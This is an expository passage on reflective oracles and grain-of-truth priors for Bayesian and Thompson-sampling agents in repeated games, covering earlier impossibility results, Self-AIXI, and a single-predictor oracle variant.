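ζ(ha) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(ha) ≥ wᵢπᵢ(ha) for every i.

The 10-bit bound follows from this inequality, so the prior contains a grain of truth for every strategy in the class. The mixture is a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with an oracle, which is the subject of *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

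The value of an action is the expected sum of future rewards, with less weight on later ones, if the player continues optimally. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight, so a calculation that stops there is accurate to within 1%. With two actions and two possible observations per round, 44 rounds can unfold in 4⁴⁴ ways, or about 3 × 10²⁶. A machine can in principle go through all of them using the mixture's probabilities, then repeat the calculation with longer horizons for more accuracy.

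The player then chooses between two actions with the same kind of query that the expected-utility agent uses in a one-off game, with the actions' values in place of expected utilities. The machine in the query has only approximations of these values, but it can still output 1 with exactly the required probability. It draws a random number digit by digit and refines the approximations until it is clear whether the number is above or below that probability.

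The best response is therefore a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of strategies that the player evaluates. This works because the oracle can answer queries about a program however long that program runs. Without an oracle, a player that evaluates the strategies by running them needs more time than they do, so its best response falls outside the class.

The class now also includes the opponent who reverses the prediction. This opponent asks the oracle whether ζ gives heads a probability above 1/2 and chooses the opposite side. Suppose the player's current beliefs give this opponent a probability of 0.9, and the other candidates together predict heads with probability 0.7. If the opponent chooses heads with probability g, ζ's prediction for heads is 0.9g + 0.07. If this were above 1/2, the opponent would never choose heads, and the prediction would be 0.07. If it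 were below 1/2, the opponent would always choose heads, and the prediction would be 0.97. The prediction must therefore be exactly 1/2, which makes g about 0.478. The oracle's random answer produces this probability. As the player becomes more certain who it is facing, g approaches 1/2, so the prediction becomes accurate.

### Earlier impossibility results

Several theorems had suggested that no large class of strategies could have this property. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for repeated games like Matching Pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once. The players must learn to predict one another, and each must always have an approximately best response in the class. The class must stay the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions. For every randomized strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomized one plays with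 at least some fixed positive probability.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class violates the condition about deterministic strategies. Let T₁, T₂, ... be the list of machines, and consider a strategy that in round t queries the oracle for Tₜ's action and takes the opposite one. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some machine Tₖ. In round k, the reversing strategy is certain to take the other action, so Tₖ cannot serve as its deterministic counterpart.

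In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different result for games with a small random real number added to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a Bayesian player randomizes only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both sides of the coin, which almost never happens after this change. The players then make deterministic choices, so either they fail to predict each other, or one of them could exploit the other and doesn't.

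Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. A payoff drawn in Foster and Young's way is almost surely uncomputable, so the theorem about the oracle's class doesn't apply to it. If the payoffs are computable, a small change in them only shifts the belief at which the player is indifferent, say from 0.5 to 0.501. The oracle can make the player's belief exactly equal to the new value, as it did with the reversing opponent. The solution therefore depends on the oracle producing exact ties, which no learning process based on approximate beliefs could do.

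### Learning in a known game

Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for players with a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues found this claim incomplete because the earlier paper did not construct the required class of strategies or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. They also corrected the claim that all players must know the others are Bayesian.

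One theorem covers repeated games with computable payoffs in which every player sees all moves and knows its own payoffs, but need not know the others'. Each player treats the others as independent, uses the mixture ζ to predict each of them, and plays a best response. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

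In Matching Pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, both end up choosing heads with probability close to 1/2, even though a Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer randomizing. Before then, they may exploit each other's habits. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who has mostly seen its opponent choose rock will choose paper, whereas at the equilibrium of a single round it would choose each action with probability 1/3.

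The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has several. If both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is an equilibrium. Patient players can also sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection. The outcome depends on the priors and the oracle. Players who initially expect defection may defect from the first round, learn that their expectations were correct, and have no reason to change.

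### Unknown games

Bayesian players can do much worse if they also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example based on Matching Pennies, in which the players see only their own rewards and don't know what the game is or that they have an opponent. The first player, who wins if the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second player always chooses heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The first could win every round by always choosing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

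A suitable prior can prevent both players from departing from their routines. Suppose each player believes with probability 70% that any departure will lead to a reward of 0 forever. Departing then has an expected reward of at most 0.3 per round, which is less than the 1/3 and 2/3 that the players get now. If both are patient, neither ever departs. They never learn that the danger doesn't exist, because the dangerous world and the real one produce the same rewards as long as they keep to their routines.

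The grain of truth doesn't help here. Both players give positive probability to the real environment and accurately predict what they will actually see, but they are wrong about actions they never take. In a known game, each player knows the payoff of every combination of moves, which rules out this kind of fear.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore. The player draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. For a while it follows the best strategy for that environment, rather than the one that maximizes expected reward over all its beliefs, and then it draws again. The length of each period depends on how much the player values the future. With a 10% discount per round, 44 rounds are enough to cover 99% of the value of the future. The share left out has to shrink to zero over time, so the periods gradually get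 longer.

A player that gives the dangerous world a probability of 70% draws another environment in 30% of periods. If departing from its routine is optimal in all of those other environments, the probability that the player is still following the routine after ten draws is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. After one departure without punishment, the player can rule out the dangerous world.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning the expected difference between the best achievable value and the player's own value shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues study games and strategies that are computable with the oracle. They prove that if every player in such a game is asymptotically optimal for the oracle's class of environments, the players approach equilibrium, even if they don't know that other players exist. For every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response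 tends to 1. Because some reflective oracle is limit computable, there are fixed limit-computable strategies that approach equilibrium in this sense in every computable game.

Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that the player can compute them to any accuracy. The usual Solomonoff weights don't qualify because they sum to less than 1, so drawing an environment may never finish. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the results would sum to 1. A Bayesian player avoids this problem because it needs only the mixture's predictions, which the oracle can complete.

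The result is weaker than the one for known games in several ways. The players are very likely to be near equilibrium at any late round, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a round after which they stay there. They learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to moves nobody makes, and their strategies need not form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Asymptotic optimality also compares values only from the current round onwards. If the danger is real and the player triggers it, the best achievable value is 0 from then on, so the player counts as optimal even though its exploration caused the loss.

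Exploration does not guarantee cooperation either. Defection is the best response in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to an opponent who defects whatever happens. Two players who have settled into mutual defection satisfy the theorem, even though both would get twice as much from mutual cooperation.

### Players that predict themselves

Players may have different sets of actions, and an environment returns observations rather than actions. Leike and colleagues encode both actions and observations as strings of bits. Wyeth and colleagues instead use an oracle that tracks the type of each symbol. If a machine fails to produce any of a player's actions, the oracle assigns the missing probability only to that player's actions, and it does the same for observations. One oracle can therefore serve all players and the environment.

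They use this oracle to study Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. An ordinary Bayesian player plans ahead by assuming it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own later choices, as if it were another player, and selects the action that is best given those predictions. This replaces the search for the best future actions with an average over likely ones. It resembles practical methods that train a model on the results of past planning so that the system needs less planning.

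Self-AIXI raises its own grain of truth problem, because the agent's actual strategy must be among those it considers possible for itself. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a class of strategies for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it holds for the oracle's class. The agent estimates the value of each action from its mixtures over strategies and environments, then compares the values by querying the oracle at threshold 1/2, as before. The resulting strategy is again a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

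This makes the agent's beliefs about itself consistent, but it may still behave poorly. Suppose a prize requires two correct moves in a row, and the agent predicts that it would get the second move wrong. It then sees no reason to make the first move, so it never learns that it would get the second move right.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that failures of this general kind can occur with a Solomonoff prior, for some choices of the programming language that determines which programs are short. The proof applies to any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that, whichever oracle it uses. At about the same time, Wyeth (2025) indicated in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that Self-AIXI can fail, without a rigorous proof. Agents whose planning horizon grows without limit avoid the problem because any fixed sequence of correct moves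 eventually falls within the horizon.

### An oracle for a single predictor

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each player predicts its own actions and observations together, using a single mixture over "universes" that contain the player. The paper shows that a reflective oracle gives these players a grain of truth. It also introduces the reflective universal inductor oracle as an alternative.

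This oracle still compares a probability with a threshold, but every query concerns the same predictor. The predictor ρ is a mixture over all permitted machines with access to the oracle:

ρ(h) = Σ w_M · λ_M(h),

where w_M is the prior weight of machine M and λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output begins with h. A query consists of a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, and the oracle compares ρ(b | h) with p under the same rules as a reflective oracle. The definition is circular, since ρ averages over machines that may query the oracle about ρ. The paper proves that for every suitable prior, there is an oracle that meets the definition.

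With a reflective oracle, programs that run forever can add arbitrary amounts of probability to a mixture. Suppose a machine that outputs 1 has half of the weight and a machine that never outputs anything has the other half. A predictor based on a reflective oracle may then give a next bit of 1 any probability from 0.5 to 1. The new oracle's predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.5, gives 0 no probability, and leaves the remaining 0.5 unassigned.

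To make this possible, a permitted machine must calculate, without consulting the oracle, a maximum number of oracle calls before it writes each bit, and then keep to it. A binary search with six queries meets this requirement, but a program that keeps querying the oracle until it receives a 1 does not. With this limit, a machine's output probabilities change continuously with the oracle's answers, without the jumps that complicated the existence proof for reflective oracles.

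The limit also restricts the players. Comparing two values exactly may take an unbounded number of calls, so a player can plan only a finite number of steps ahead and can only choose an action whose value is within some error of the best. All players must also share one prior, because the prior is part of the oracle's definition. A reflective oracle allows players with different priors and unlimited planning horizons.

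The new oracle is less useful for estimating the output of an arbitrary program. A fast program can find ρ's prediction for the next bit by binary search, but it cannot query the oracle about a single slow program of its choice. The argument for the collapse of time classes therefore doesn't apply directly. The oracle does allow learning from data. If a permitted machine produces a long sequence of bits, ρ's predictions for the rest of the sequence converge to the machine's own probabilities.

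This is enough for players to learn about one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that players approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium if their planning horizons grow without limit and their errors shrink to zero. This version of the equilibrium allows the players' strategies to be correlated through their shared history. Each player's strategy is then approximately optimal according to that player's beliefs, which may treat the player's own action as evidence about what the others will do.

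This kind of belief can lead players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose a player thinks that, whichever action it chooses, its opponent will choose the same one with probability s. With the earlier payoffs, it expects 2s/3 from cooperating and s/3 + (1 − s) from defecting, so cooperation is better if s is above 3/4. For an exact copy, s is 1, so two copies that reason this way both cooperate. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues construct hold the opponent's probabilities fixed when they compare actions, so they defect even against a copy.

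The paper shows that a Solomonoff prior always contains some correlation between a player and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. But the correlation may be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. A player that always defects gets no direct evidence of what its opponent would have done if the player had cooperated, so a mistaken belief that s is below 3/4 can persist.
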